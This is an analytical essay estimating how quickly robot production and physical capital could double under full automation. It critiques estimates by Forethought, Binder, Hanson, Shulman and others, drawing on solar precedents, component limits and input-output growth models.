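The precedents may understate how fast output could double. Solar manufacturers doubled output this fast while much of their capacity stood idle, so stronger demand would have sped them up, as it did for wartime tank makers. Their reliance on human labour is a weaker reason to expect faster growth, because a shortage of workers was probably not what held them back. Solar factories employed only around half a million people worldwide in 2021 and could hire more from other industries. Full automation would ease a labour constraint that limits the whole economy much more than it limited solar.

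The more serious problem is that solar, like wartime weapons production, could draw on the rest of the economy. By 2021, companies had invested a total of almost $100 billion in solar factories, which used less than 0.2% of the energy consumed by industry worldwide. The factories' energy use could double almost nine times before it equalled that of all industry. Mines, power stations and machine builders hardly had to expand to supply them.

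American panel assembly is an extreme case. US factories made 126% more panels in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, a doubling time of about ten months. Yet the assembly plants relied mostly on imported cells, and the country could make only about 3 GW of silicon cells a year, by the industry association's estimate. The same reasoning applies to companies. Todd notes that Tesla more than doubled its car production in many years and that many large companies have sustained growth of around 30% a year. He treats 30% as a lower bound for scaling up robots, but it is not a lower bound for all physical capital, because companies can take customers, workers and suppliers from one another.

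Solar manufacturing is now large enough to strain the supply of silver, which cell makers use for electrical contacts. Their share of the world's silver demand rose from about 10% at the start of the decade to 17% in 2024. At the old rate of use per panel, solar could double fewer than three more times before it needed all the silver now sold. In January 2026 the silver price reached $113 an ounce, up from $30 a year earlier, and silver paste made up 20–30% of the cost of a TOPCon cell. Many cell makers cut production. They are also replacing silver with copper, and LONGi, one of the largest, planned to start mass production with copper contacts in the second quarter of 2026. Substitution works well when one product is short of one metal, but it would be harder if every industry were doubling at once, because the makers of motors, cables and transformers would need the copper too.

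## How fast is robot production growing, and how fast could it grow?

Production of humanoid robots has been doubling about every six months, though from a tiny base. Production of robotic arms, which factories already use in large numbers, takes most of a decade to double. If robots suddenly became good enough to do most manual work, Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could be making 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, or perhaps 5–10 million. They assume that human engineers and workers run the factories, so their estimates apply to the start of a scale-up, before robots do much to build more robots.

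### Production today

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–25 trend |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |

The International Federation of Robotics reports that industrial robot installations grew 11% in 2025, a little faster than the trend for arms in the table. But it forecasts only 806,000 installations in 2029. At the growth rate this implies, annual installations would take more than nine years to double.

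Denain and Rivière distrust the humanoid trend for two reasons. Growing from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than growing from 500,000 to a million. And most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, because the robots can't yet do much useful work. They consider quadrupeds a better guide, since customers use them for inspection and security. Chinese makers have also undercut the prices of Boston Dynamics, an American pioneer, by more than 90%, and the cheapest quadrupeds now cost about $1,600.

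Humanoid robot shipments kept growing fast in the first half of 2026, although nobody knows exactly how many robots were shipped. Estimates range from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). Market researchers agree more closely on the growth rate. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives a total of just over 22,000, almost four times as many as a year earlier, so shipments doubled about every six months. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, up 432%, which is a doubling every five months, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026).

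Counterpoint counted 16,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches that, shipments for the year will be about 54,000, or 3.4 times the 2025 figure. Growth may be slowing slightly, since third-quarter shipments were 45% above the average quarter in the first half, a pace that doubles shipments in about eight months.

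Most of these robots still don't do productive work. Counterpoint Research estimates that entertainment, research and training-data collection took more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026. Manufacturing and warehouses took 18%, or about 4,000 robots. Eastmoney reports that parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the third quarter's growth. The founder of the manufacturer UBTech, quoted by the China research institute MERICS, says humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans". Demand for robots that don't do productive work could disappear quickly, or it could be tiny compared with the demand for a robot that can replace a worker.

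Forecasters who don't assume a breakthrough expect growth to slow. IDC (2026) forecasts shipments of just over 510,000 in 2030, which is five doublings in five years from 16,000 in 2025.

### Factories

To make many more robots, a company first needs a place to build them. Denain and Rivière estimate that building a new factory in China usually takes 10–12 months, or 6–9 months if cost is not a constraint. They estimate two years or more in most Western countries. Their best comparison is Tesla's Shanghai car plant, which went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Converting an existing car plant in the United States takes 6–10 months.

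One estimate of how much factory space humanoids need is based on RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot plant where the American robot maker Agility aims to build 10,000 robots a year. If the plant achieves 60% of that target, as the estimate assumes, it will make 0.09 robots per square foot each year, close to the figure for car factories. At this density, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. RoboFab currently makes only 150–500 robots a year, so its output would have to rise at least twelvefold to reach the assumed density. The similarity to car factories therefore supports the estimate better than RoboFab does.

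Those 20 plants would need about 40,000 workers to build and then 40,000–120,000 to run. Scaling up RoboFab's staffing plan in proportion gives nearly 800,000 workers to run them, though large plants should need fewer people per robot. Even that is small compared with the world's manufacturing workforce, so a shortage of assembly workers is unlikely to limit robot production at first.

Tesla is already testing how fast a car plant can switch to making robots. It stopped making two car models in Fremont, California, in early May 2026 and converted their line to build its Optimus humanoid robot. By August it was building several hundred robots a week, up from a few dozen in the second quarter (Lambert 2026, *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*). Tesla used most of them internally for testing, training and data collection.

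As with battery factories, reaching full production takes more than installing equipment. In October, Elon Musk said that Tesla had installed most of a line designed to build a million robots a year, but would need at least another year to reach that rate (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). Parts of the design are still changing, the hands wear out, and Tesla's engineers doubt that some custom gears are reliable. Suppliers also struggle to maintain quality at high volume.

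Production can grow very quickly early in a ramp-up. The American company Figure says it went from making one humanoid a day to one an hour in under 120 days. But one an hour, around the clock, is still fewer than 9,000 a year, and a single factory can't keep increasing its output 24-fold every four months.

### Components

For each component, Denain and Rivière divide the world's yearly output by the number one robot needs. This gives an upper limit on yearly robot production, assuming robot makers could buy the entire supply.

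| Component | Humanoids a year that current world output could support |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

Reducers limit humanoid production the most. These precision gears sit between a motor and a joint and convert the motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and the humanoid in this calculation uses six, so that is enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year. The true limit is lower because other machines need reducers too. Cameras, bearings and batteries are far from limiting production. The estimated limits for parts such as servo motors are probably too low,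 because public data on their production is scarce.

The ceiling also depends on the robot's design. The calculation assumes a fairly simple humanoid with about 22 reducers and without very dexterous hands. Robots with hands as complex as those Tesla is developing could need three times as many reducers. If all the extra reducers were strain wave gears, the compact type used in fingers, current output would support only about 210,000 robots a year. Existing suppliers may also be unable to make enough gears that small.

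Reducer production can grow because it doesn't need clean rooms or the nanometre precision of chipmaking, and Chinese companies are already investing heavily. Denain and Rivière think a fourfold increase by 2030 is a reasonable minimum, and that a surge in demand could bring a 10- to 30-fold increase. Counting from their April 2026 report, a 10- to 30-fold increase means doubling every 11 to 17 months. Polysilicon makers doubled their capacity about every 17 months between 2021 and 2024. A 10-fold increase therefore has a good precedent, but a 30-fold increase would require reducer makers to expand considerably faster than the polysilicon industry did.

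### What could production reach by the end of 2030?

Denain and Rivière imagine that robots become highly capable, and demand surges, at the end of 2027. They expect humanoid production to reach about 200,000 a year by then, assuming growth slows somewhat from its current trend. Output in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to 64,000 a year, so it would have to double about every ten months to reach 200,000, which looks realistic.

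The last column of the table is calculated from their starting point of 200,000.

| Yearly rate at the end of 2030 | Denain and Rivière's judgement | Implied doubling time from the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5–3 million | clearly achievable | 9–12 months |
| 5–10 million | plausible if reducer capacity grows fast and factories open on schedule | 6–8 months |
| over 15 million | only if things go unusually well | under 6 months |

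Even the cautious range requires output to double at least once a year for three years. Companies would spend much of 2028 building factories. If output hardly grew that year, reaching the middle range would require it to double every four to five months in 2029 and 2030, whereas American tank makers took 5.6 months to double their output in the Second World War. Applying the wartime multipliers without checking factories or components gives a higher range of 10–30 million.

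Simpler robots could be produced in larger numbers. For quadrupeds, the central estimate is 8–15 million a year by the end of 2030. Drones don't need purpose-built factories, so 100–200 million a year seems achievable. A billion would require an enormous expansion in propeller production.

### Falling costs

Todd makes a rougher estimate of what would happen to the price of a robot. Cheaper robots take fewer resources to build, which shortens their payback time. He starts with a humanoid that costs $100,000 when companies make about 10,000 a year, and assumes that cost falls 20% with each doubling of production. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so the cost falls to

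$100,000 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ $10,700.

The estimated cost is very sensitive to the 20% figure. Todd notes that estimates from other industries range from 5% to 40%. At 5% the robot would still cost about $60,000, and at 40% it would cost about $600. He uses yearly production, although experience curves normally use cumulative production. The two rise by about the same factor if growth is steady.

He thinks the cost could eventually fall further, to around $2,000, because a humanoid contains about a tenth as much material as a car. That seems optimistic if precision parts account for most of the cost. A Siemens speaker said that actuators, the motor and gear units that move the joints, make up 62% of a humanoid's cost (Humanoid.guide, 2026). At that share, cutting the robot's total cost by 90% would require actuator prices to fall by at least 84%, even if everything else were free.

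A $10,000 robot that worked around the clock for three years would cost about $0.40 an hour, plus a similar amount for maintenance and $0.03 for electricity. Running the AI might add $10 an hour at first, but Todd expects that cost to become negligible within six years. He thinks buyers could want a billion robots a year at such prices.

He also suggests that converted car factories might supply them in under five years. Carmakers process about 135 billion kilograms of vehicles a year, and a robot weighs about 80 kilograms, so even at 50% efficiency the same capacity could make close to a billion robots a year. But this assumes that a kilogram of robot takes no more capacity to make than a kilogram of car. Denain and Rivière estimate that a billion humanoids would need about 2,000 times the current output of planetary reducers, which car factories don't make. A commenter on Todd's post similarly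 argues that suppliers and precision assembly limit production more than factories do. The estimate based on components is more credible for the first few years.

Todd calculates that, without car factories, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years of annual doubling. A sceptic interviewed in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* similarly expects it to take 10–20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion robots in use. Even this forecast implies that the number in use would double every 8 to 22 months, starting from the roughly 55,000 humanoids shipped in 2025 and the first nine months of 2026.

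### What the estimates leave out

Both estimates assume robots that can already do the work. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that better AI alone won't produce them, because human hands have around 17,000 touch receptors, while one robot hand from Unitree has 94 sensors. Better hands may need new materials and actuators, which engineers have to test physically. One reader replies that people learn to operate remote-controlled robots within hours, so a very capable AI should get much more out of existing hardware. That may be enough for warehouses, but full automation includes tasks that need good hands. If those hands require new components, manufacturers would have to build some of the supply chain from almost nothing.

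Denain and Rivière also exclude robots building robots and AI directing the scale-up from their timelines. They expect robot labour to shorten these timelines, but only after the first few waves of production, and they do not estimate the effect of AI management. Todd guesses, without calculating it, that superintelligent AI could make the scale-up 2–10 times faster than past ones. Forethought also expects AI to direct human workers first, followed by autonomous robot factories that can replicate themselves. Slow growth in the next few years would therefore be consistent with estimates that capital could later double every year or faster.

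Robots could take over their own assembly early. Even the 800,000 workers implied by RoboFab's staffing plan are fewer than the humanoids that factories would make in a year at the low end of the range for 2030. But a shortage of assembly workers is probably not the main constraint, so replacing them would not speed up production much. To do that, robots would also have to make the reducers and the machine tools that cut them, and build the new plants. Neither estimate covers the steel, electricity and mining that this would require.

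## How did the first estimates arrive at a doubling time of about a year?

The first estimates came from short calculations, and in most of them, whether the answer is one year or several depends on one or two guesses. Forethought made the most detailed estimate. It calculated a doubling time of two years from data on US manufacturing, then reduced it to one year by assuming that AI would run factories two to four times as productively as people do. Four earlier estimates are also near a year, but partly by coincidence.

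### Four earlier estimates

NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) describes a factory that would land on the Moon and build copies of itself. A team designed it at a summer study in 1980. They imagined a 100-ton "seed" that would use only local resources and established ways of processing materials, and gave it one year to make another 100 tons of the same machinery. The team chose the year first, as a trial value, and then estimated how much machinery, power and computing a factory would need to meet it. They chose the mass in much the same way. According to the book *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, 100 tons seemed a credible load for NASA to land on the Moon. The study suggests that a one-year factory is conceivable, but it is not evidence that one year is likely.

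How quickly such factories would multiply depends partly on how they divide the work. If each factory builds its own copy, the number doubles every year, and one seed becomes 512 factories after a year of setup and nine years of doubling. If all the factories work together on each new copy, the copies start helping sooner, and there are about 12,000 factories after the same ten years. Growth then approaches that of continuous reinvestment, which has a doubling time of 8.3 months.

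The team worried more about closure, their term for whether the factory could make every material, part and tool it needs. If it could make 99% of its own mass, each copy would still need a ton of imports from Earth, and a system building a million tons of copies a year would need 10,000 tons of imports a year. A whole economy already makes all its own parts, so this problem could be left out of the later estimates.

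Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), estimated that world output would double every 18 months once machines could do human jobs, compared with every 16 years before. He used a standard growth model in which output depends on technology, labour, computers and all other capital. Machines that can replace workers join the labour supply once they are cheap enough to be worth building. With Hanson's numbers, the steady growth rate is then

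g = (a + 0.27p) / 0.23.

Here a is the yearly improvement in general technology, which Hanson sets at 1%, and p is the rate at which computer prices fall. He assumes that prices halve every two years, so p is about 0.35 and g is 0.45. The 0.27 is the combined weight of labour and computers in production. The 0.23 reflects diminishing returns, which Hanson included to make the model conservative, so doubling every input raises output by only 71%.

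Almost all of this growth comes from falling computer prices. If they stopped falling, p would be zero and the formula would give 4.3% a year, the same as the model's growth rate before machine intelligence. In recent estimates, the fast growth comes from machines building more machines with today's technology. Hanson's model would give no speed-up under that assumption, so its agreement with those estimates is mostly a coincidence.

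The result is also sensitive to its assumptions. Raising the weights of the inputs by a fifth cuts the doubling time to less than six months. Reserving some jobs for humans, with a weight of 0.05, lengthens it to 27 months. Hanson ignores depreciation and assumes that new capital starts work instantly, and both simplifications make the estimated growth faster.

The researcher Carl Shulman discussed physical capital more directly in a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. A human factory worker might earn $50,000 a year, he said, so a robot that worked as well as the best humans without stopping could do a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of work a year. If the robot cost $50,000, it would pay for itself within months. Shulman added that this financial return would diverge from the physical return. Today a company might spread the cost of a factory over ten years. If the whole industrial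 system has to double in one year, the factory has to earn most of its return in that year, so the capital cost of each product rises about tenfold.

That tenfold figure is about right. Suppose a tenth of factories wear out each year. An economy that isn't growing only has to replace that tenth. An economy that doubles every year grows at a continuous rate of 69% a year, so it has to build at a rate of 79% of its existing stock per year, 69% for growth and 10% for replacement. That is about eight times as much building for the same output.

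Shulman expected other savings to offset the increase. He thought larger scale, better designs and no longer paying for human cognitive work could cut costs tenfold or more, which would bring the doubling time below a year and eventually down to months. This part of his estimate is much less secure, because at the 20% experience curve that Todd uses for robots, a tenfold fall in cost requires roughly a thousandfold increase in production. His estimate also assumes that technology improves, so it is more optimistic than one that holds technology fixed.

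In AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, superintelligent AI runs special economic zones full of new factories. By the end of 2028, these factories make a million robots a month, a higher rate than Denain and Rivière consider plausible for humanoids two years later. The scenario estimates that the zones' economy would double in about a year if it were fully autonomous, and that trade with the human economy makes it grow faster. The main argument for the one-year figure is that a modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year.

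Weight is a poor measure here. A car plant assembles steel, glass and parts made elsewhere, and the comparison leaves out the weight of the steel mills, parts factories and power stations that supply it. A kilogram of machine tool may also be much harder to make than a kilogram of car. US manufacturing as a whole takes about two years to add value equal to its own capital, so the car factory probably overstates how fast the rest of industry could grow.

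| Estimate | What doubles | Doubling time | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, 1980 study | A lunar factory | 1 year | Chosen as a design target |
| Hanson, 2001 | World output | 18 months | Growth model with falling computer prices |
| Shulman on the Dwarkesh Podcast, 2023 | Robots and the industry behind them | Under a year, later months | Robot payback, with costs that rise and fall about tenfold |
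| AI 2027, 2025 | An autonomous robot economy | About 1 year | Weight of cars that a car factory makes |

The recent estimates are not independent of each other either. Shulman said in the interview that he had advised Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's analysis, on earlier work about AI progress. AI 2027 refers readers to Forethought's analysis and basically agrees with it. Forethought thanks Binder for suggesting one of its two methods, which he later developed in much more detail. Several people arrived at about a year, but their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately.

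### The stage before robots

Forethought expects AI to raise output sharply by directing human workers, before robots can do all physical work. Workers might carry phones or other sensors that let an AI system watch what they do and advise them in real time. AI could also coordinate large projects and improve how whole factories run. Forethought multiplies three factors to estimate a one-off, roughly tenfold increase in physical output.

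| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Workers become as productive as the best | 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5–2 times the average |
| Firms become as well run as the best | 3 | Firms far above average are 1.7–3.7 times as productive |
| Office workers move to manual jobs | 2 | A guess |

The product is 12, which Forethought rounds down to 10. Even if we accept the guess about office workers, the product could be anywhere from about 5, using the low ends of the two measured ranges, to about 15, using the high ends.

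Some of the gains probably overlap. A firm can be unusually productive because it employs unusually good workers, so multiplying the two factors can count the same advantage twice. It can also be productive because it has better equipment, which AI advice can't supply. Forethought allows for this by using firms two standard deviations above average, compared with three for workers.

A bigger difficulty is that the workers would need machines. Under the textbook assumption that capital earns a third of income, four times as much effective labour with the same machines raises output only 2.5-fold. If better management still tripled output, the total gain would be 7.6-fold. In steelmaking or power generation, the gain would probably be much smaller, because extra workers can't make a furnace or turbine produce several times as much.

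Shulman reached a similar figure of five to ten times by comparing incomes instead. He said world income averages around $10,000 a year per person, while skilled workers in rich countries can earn over $100,000. AI coaching could close much of that gap by supplying the skills that poorer workers lack. But he called this a "naive view" because it ignores the delay in building new tools for them. Much of the gap between rich and poor countries comes from equipment and infrastructure, so building these could take up most of the time needed for such a gain.

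A tenfold gain would equal a little over three doublings of output, but it could happen only once. Physical capital would not increase tenfold, although factories that produced more could build new capital faster.

### From factory output to a doubling time

Forethought's preferred method starts from the ratio of US manufacturing's output, $2.6 trillion a year, to its capital, $5.4 trillion. If all that output were new factories and machines, manufacturing would need about 2.1 years to produce as much capital as it started with.

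Forethought then makes four adjustments. Complex factories can take more than a year to build, which lengthens the doubling time, but Forethought considers this effect small because companies have built very ambitious factories in less than a year. The calculation also leaves out labour, which is very roughly half the cost of producing capital. Robots would probably cost less than workers, and automated factories could run day and night, so Forethought expects the longer hours to outweigh the cost of labour. Finally, it assumes that superhuman AI management could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. The result is "roughly 1 year or less".

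Forethought does not quantify the gain from longer hours, so the table shows how much the answer depends on it. The middle row is closest to Forethought's own assumptions.

| Labour and operating hours | Doubling time before better management | Doubling time after a 2–4-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Robots take half of output, as workers did, and hours stay the same | 4.2 years | 1–2.1 years |
| Labour costs and longer hours cancel out | 2.1 years | 6–12 months |
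| Robots cost almost nothing and longer hours double output | 1 year | 3–6 months |

The doubling time ranges from three months to two years with the gain from AI management. Without that gain, it ranges from one to four years, and the middle case stays at two years.

The evidence for the management gain is weak. Forethought bases it on the same comparisons of workers and firms that it used for AI-directed labour. Workers who are twice as good and firms that are three times as good would together give a sixfold gain, which Forethought reduces to between twofold and fourfold because building factories quickly is hard. But studies of individual workers measure output per worker, and after full automation the scarce resource is machinery. A robot that works twice as fast saves the cost of a second robot, but it doubles the factory's output only if the other machines can handle the extra work.

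The comparison between firms is more relevant, since good management can keep expensive equipment running and reduce waste. But a gain of that size would have to apply to chemical plants and power stations as well as to badly run workshops. I expect the gain to vary a lot between industries, and those that gained least would limit how quickly everything could double.

One correction shortens the estimate instead. The 2.1 years is a payback time, which corresponds to a doubling time of about 19 months with continuous reinvestment and 5% wear a year. Delays in building new plants would lengthen the doubling time again, so using the payback time in its place is not a large error here, though it makes the result look simpler than it is.

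### From a robot's earnings to a doubling time

In its other method, Forethought imagines that humanoid robots able to do any manual job appear tomorrow, at today's prices, with unlimited AI to control them. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours and, with good direction, get twice as much done per hour, so it would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

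Forethought recognises that five months is too short. One reason is the factory cost that Shulman described. The price of a robot today includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, because the factory will go on making robots for years. If companies now spread that cost over ten years, doubling in one year would multiply the factory cost per robot by ten, and doubling in two years would multiply it by five.

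The other reason is that rushed construction costs more. Forethought says that building a factory takes one to two years, and that doubling the robot population in five months would require companies to build factories in weeks. That overstates the problem, because companies can build many factories at once. Forethought concludes that both effects become minor at a doubling time of around two years, and lengthens its estimate to one to two years.

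It supports the two-year figure by claiming that a robot does six times as much work in two years as in five months, while factory costs rise only fivefold. The correct multiple is 4.8, since a robot does $100,000 worth of work in five months, which equals its price, and $480,000 worth in two years. If factory costs made up the robot's entire price, a fivefold rise would bring that price to $500,000, and two years of work would fall just short of paying for a replacement.

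In reality factories account for only part of the price. Call that part k. For a doubling time of T years, Forethought's rule implies that a robot pays for its replacement when

$240,000 × T = $100,000 × (1 − k + 10k/T).

The left side is the work a robot does before the next doubling. The right side is the cost of a new robot, with its factory costs multiplied by 10/T. Solving for T gives the middle column of the table below. Forethought doesn't estimate k, but its range of one to two years covers the doubling times for almost all values of k from 16% to 100%.

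Forethought then shortens the estimate again, to about a year or less. If half the cost of a robot now pays for human cognitive work, AI could halve the robot's cost, and Forethought assumes the doubling time would halve too. But under Forethought's own rule for factory costs, the doubling time would fall by only about a third, because faster growth raises the factory cost per robot. The last column applies this correction.

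| Factories' share of a robot's price | Doubling time | Doubling time if robots cost half as much |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 12 months | 8 months |
| 30% | 15 months | 10 months |
| 100% | 24 months | 17 months |

The estimate is still about a year after this correction if AI halves the cost. That seems uncertain for mass-produced robots, because much of the cognitive work in a new robot goes into design and engineering, and mass production already spreads that cost over many more units.

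A more serious weakness is the value assigned to the robot's work. A manual worker earns $40,000 because workers are scarce, and the same work would earn far less in a world with billions of robots. The five-month payback therefore applies to the first robots on the market. Once robots are plentiful, the doubling time depends on how many hours of robot work and how much machinery it takes to build another robot, and today's wages are a poor guide to either. Forethought seems right to put less weight on this method than on the one based on factory output.

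### One year or a few years?

Forethought's conclusion is less definite than its headline number. In its main text, it estimates a doubling time on the order of a year, "rather than a month or a decade", and both of its methods give about a year or less. It then says the real world might be towards the faster end because people would help to build the first robots, existing factories could switch to making them, and products such as solar panels have doubled about every two years when demand was high. But in the next sentence it puts initial doubling times at "a few years, rather than months or decades".

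Over ten years, capital that doubles every year grows about 1,000-fold, compared with about tenfold if it doubles every three years. Forethought uses the one-year figure to estimate that later doublings could take days or weeks. But it calls the analysis a rough research note and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions, so its one-year figure is probably best read as a range from somewhat under a year to a few years.

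Both methods also assume that owners reinvest everything. With a one-year payback time and 5% wear, capital would then double in about nine months, but it would take 4.6 years if owners reinvested only a fifth, as people do today. Even if Forethought is right about the machines, "a few years" could be the better description of the doubling time because people want to consume more of what the machines make.

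The single ratio covers only manufacturing, so it may miss another delay. Manufacturers buy ore, electricity and transport from industries outside the $5.4 trillion, and those industries would have to double too. A power company may need far more capital than a machine builder to produce a dollar of value. If so, a fully automated economy would have to spend much of its output on power plants and would grow more slowly than the manufacturing figures suggest.

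## What do input-output tables say about the fastest possible growth?

Input-output tables are official accounts of what each industry buys from every other, so calculations based on them can include the mines, power plants and railways that a ratio for manufacturing leaves out. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses the American tables to calculate that a fully automated economy with 2017 production methods could double in about 1.2 years if plants kept today's working hours and nobody consumed anything. With much longer hours, and allowing for construction delays and costlier materials and energy, his estimate is nine months to 1.2 years. Both estimates are for an economy that already has the right mix of industries for fast growth, which no economy has today.

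### From purchase records to a growth rate

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. Statisticians ask businesses what they buy and from whom, then add up the answers by industry. The table shows, for example, how much electricity goes into aluminium and how much aluminium goes into aircraft. According to Binder, Leontief's 1945 projection of American steel requirements for 1950 was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. Military planners adopted the method to study how fast industry could mobilise for another war.

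How fast industries can grow depends on their purchases and on the buildings and equipment they need, which last for years. Leontief's dynamic model includes both. As *Dynamic intersectoral models with power-law memory* (2017) describes it, industries use up part of total output and invest the rest, and the investment they need depends on how fast their output grows.

Von Neumann (1945), in *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, worked out how fast an economy can grow when industries make goods out of each other's products. He assumed that doubling every input doubles output, that labour and natural resources can expand without limit, and that people reinvest all income beyond the necessities of life. He proved that under these assumptions, the available production methods determine a single rate of steady growth, which equals the interest rate. An economy that doubled every year would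 therefore have an interest rate of 100%, so delaying returns would be very expensive.

The assumption about labour was false for every economy of von Neumann's time, but full automation would make it roughly true. Natural resources would still be limited.

Economists have applied this theory to real countries before. *Efficient paths of accumulation and the turnpike of the Japanese economy* (Murakami, Tokoyama and Tsukui, 1970) studied Japan's "turnpike", the path of fastest balanced growth. *A Nonlinear Open von Neumann Model and Its Application* (Csernatony, Ligeti and Medvegyev, 1984) adapted the theory for economic planning in Hungary. That model included wages, consumption and foreign trade. Binder leaves out trade and consumption, and replaces wages with the cost of robots and computing.

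### A two-industry example

The calculation rests on one equation:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx.

Here x is the list of each industry's yearly output. Ax is the part that industries use up as materials and energy, and Dx is the part that replaces worn-out capital. K is how much of each capital good an industry needs per unit of yearly output, so gKx is the new capital that all industries need to grow at rate g. The Von Neumann growth rate is the largest g for which the equation has a solution with positive outputs.

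Suppose an economy makes only machines and energy. Machines are the only capital, and nothing wears out.

| To make one unit a year of | Energy used up | Machines needed as capital |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 0.2 | 1 |
| Energy | 0.1 | 3 |

If the economy makes m units of machines and e units of energy, the energy has to cover what both industries use:

e = 0.2m + 0.1e, so e = 0.22m.

All the machines go into new capital for both industries:

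m = g(m + 3e) = 1.67gm, so g = 1/1.67 = 0.60.

Each unit of annual machine output requires 1.67 units of capital, 1 in the machine factory and 0.67 in the power plants that supply it, so capital doubles in 1.2 years. Counting only the machine factory would give a growth rate of g = 1 per year and a doubling time of 8.3 months.

If power plants are more expensive, so that energy needs 6 units of capital instead of 3, the total rises to 2.33, g falls to 0.43 and doubling takes 1.6 years. That is 40% longer, even though energy is less than a fifth of output.

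The solution also determines the proportions between the industries. In the original example, 60% of the machines have to be in machine factories and 40% in power plants. An economy with too few power plants couldn't run all its factories, and one with too many would have wasted machines on plants it didn't need.

The same reasoning works for hundreds of industries, though solving the equations takes a computer. Industries that serve only consumers drop out of the calculation, because no maker of capital goods buys from them. Binder concludes that such an economy could grow just as fast whether or not AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters. The result requires automating factories, mines, building sites and power plants, but not every job.

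### The American economy without wages

The latest detailed US tables cover 402 industries in 2017, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses 398 of them. Companion tables show each industry's stock of equipment and structures. The paper divides this capital into about 60 types, such as lorries and warehouses, and matches each type to the industry that makes it. It also assigns public infrastructure, such as roads, to the industries that use it.

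The model also gives each industry its own depreciation rate. Capital in electricity and other utilities depreciates at around 3% a year, since most of it is long-lived power plants and lines. In electronics manufacturing, the rate is above 15%.

If labour were free and plants worked their present hours, Binder's economy would grow at a rate of 0.61 a year and double in 1.1 years. Forethought's ratio for manufacturing gives a doubling time of about 1.6 years with the same kind of reinvestment. Binder's economy grows faster even though it includes more industries, probably because a fifth of its output is construction, which needs little equipment for each dollar of work.

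Running equipment for more hours raises the growth rate further. If a steel mill runs twice as many hours, each tonne of steel needs half as much mill but the same amount of ore and electricity. In the equation, K shrinks and A stays the same. The table gives growth rates per year, with doubling times in brackets.

| Operating hours | Free labour | Central robot and computing costs | Tenfold costs |
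|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.33 (2.1 years) |
| Full production on existing shifts | 0.77 (11 months) | 0.72 (12 months) | 0.42 (1.7 years) |
| Emergency | 0.85 (10 months) | 0.79 (11 months) | 0.46 (1.5 years) |
| 168 hours a week | 1.38 (6 months) | 1.26 (7 months) | 0.69 (1.0 years) |

At emergency utilisation, plants run day and night, as they would in a war, but still stop for maintenance and tool changes. In the last row, plants never stop. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between these two rows, because robots could do maintenance faster than human crews but machines would still need to cool down.

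Running machines harder may also wear them out faster, but the official depreciation rates depend only on age. If wear rose in proportion to output, growth would be about 2.5 percentage points lower at emergency utilisation and 9 points lower at 168 hours a week, which is a small correction.

The hours assumed for mining and construction are a bigger problem for the last row. Binder takes factory hours from a Census Bureau survey of how long plants operate, but he takes mining and construction hours from employment statistics, which give 46 and 40 hours a week. Those seem to be the hours people work, not the hours machines run. An oil well already pumps around the clock, so if the model counts it as idle for nearly three-quarters of the week, it overstates the gain from continuous operation. The emergency row is more reliable, although it also assumes that every industry can run through the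 night.

### What robots and computing add

The economy would still have to build the robots and computers that do the work, so labour wouldn't be free. *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore adds two industries, one for robots and one for computers, for a total of 400.

A robot body costs $30,000 in the central case and, by working nearly all the time, replaces about four full-time workers who cost $70,000 a year each. Replacing a dollar of yearly physical labour therefore takes about ten cents' worth of robots. An industry that now spends 30 cents of every dollar of output on physical labour would need to own only about three cents' worth of robots per dollar of output, so robots have little effect on the result.

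For computing, Binder uses Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that 10¹⁵ calculations per second is probably enough to match a human brain. A server with eight AI chips does about 30 times that. Because the server can run all 8,760 hours in a year and people work about 2,000, one server could replace roughly 130 workers. The server costs $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling, power equipment and networking. Binder says it would pay for itself in about a week, but his figures for wages and costs imply 17 days. At the cloud prices he assumes, the computing for one worker costs about $1,100 a year.

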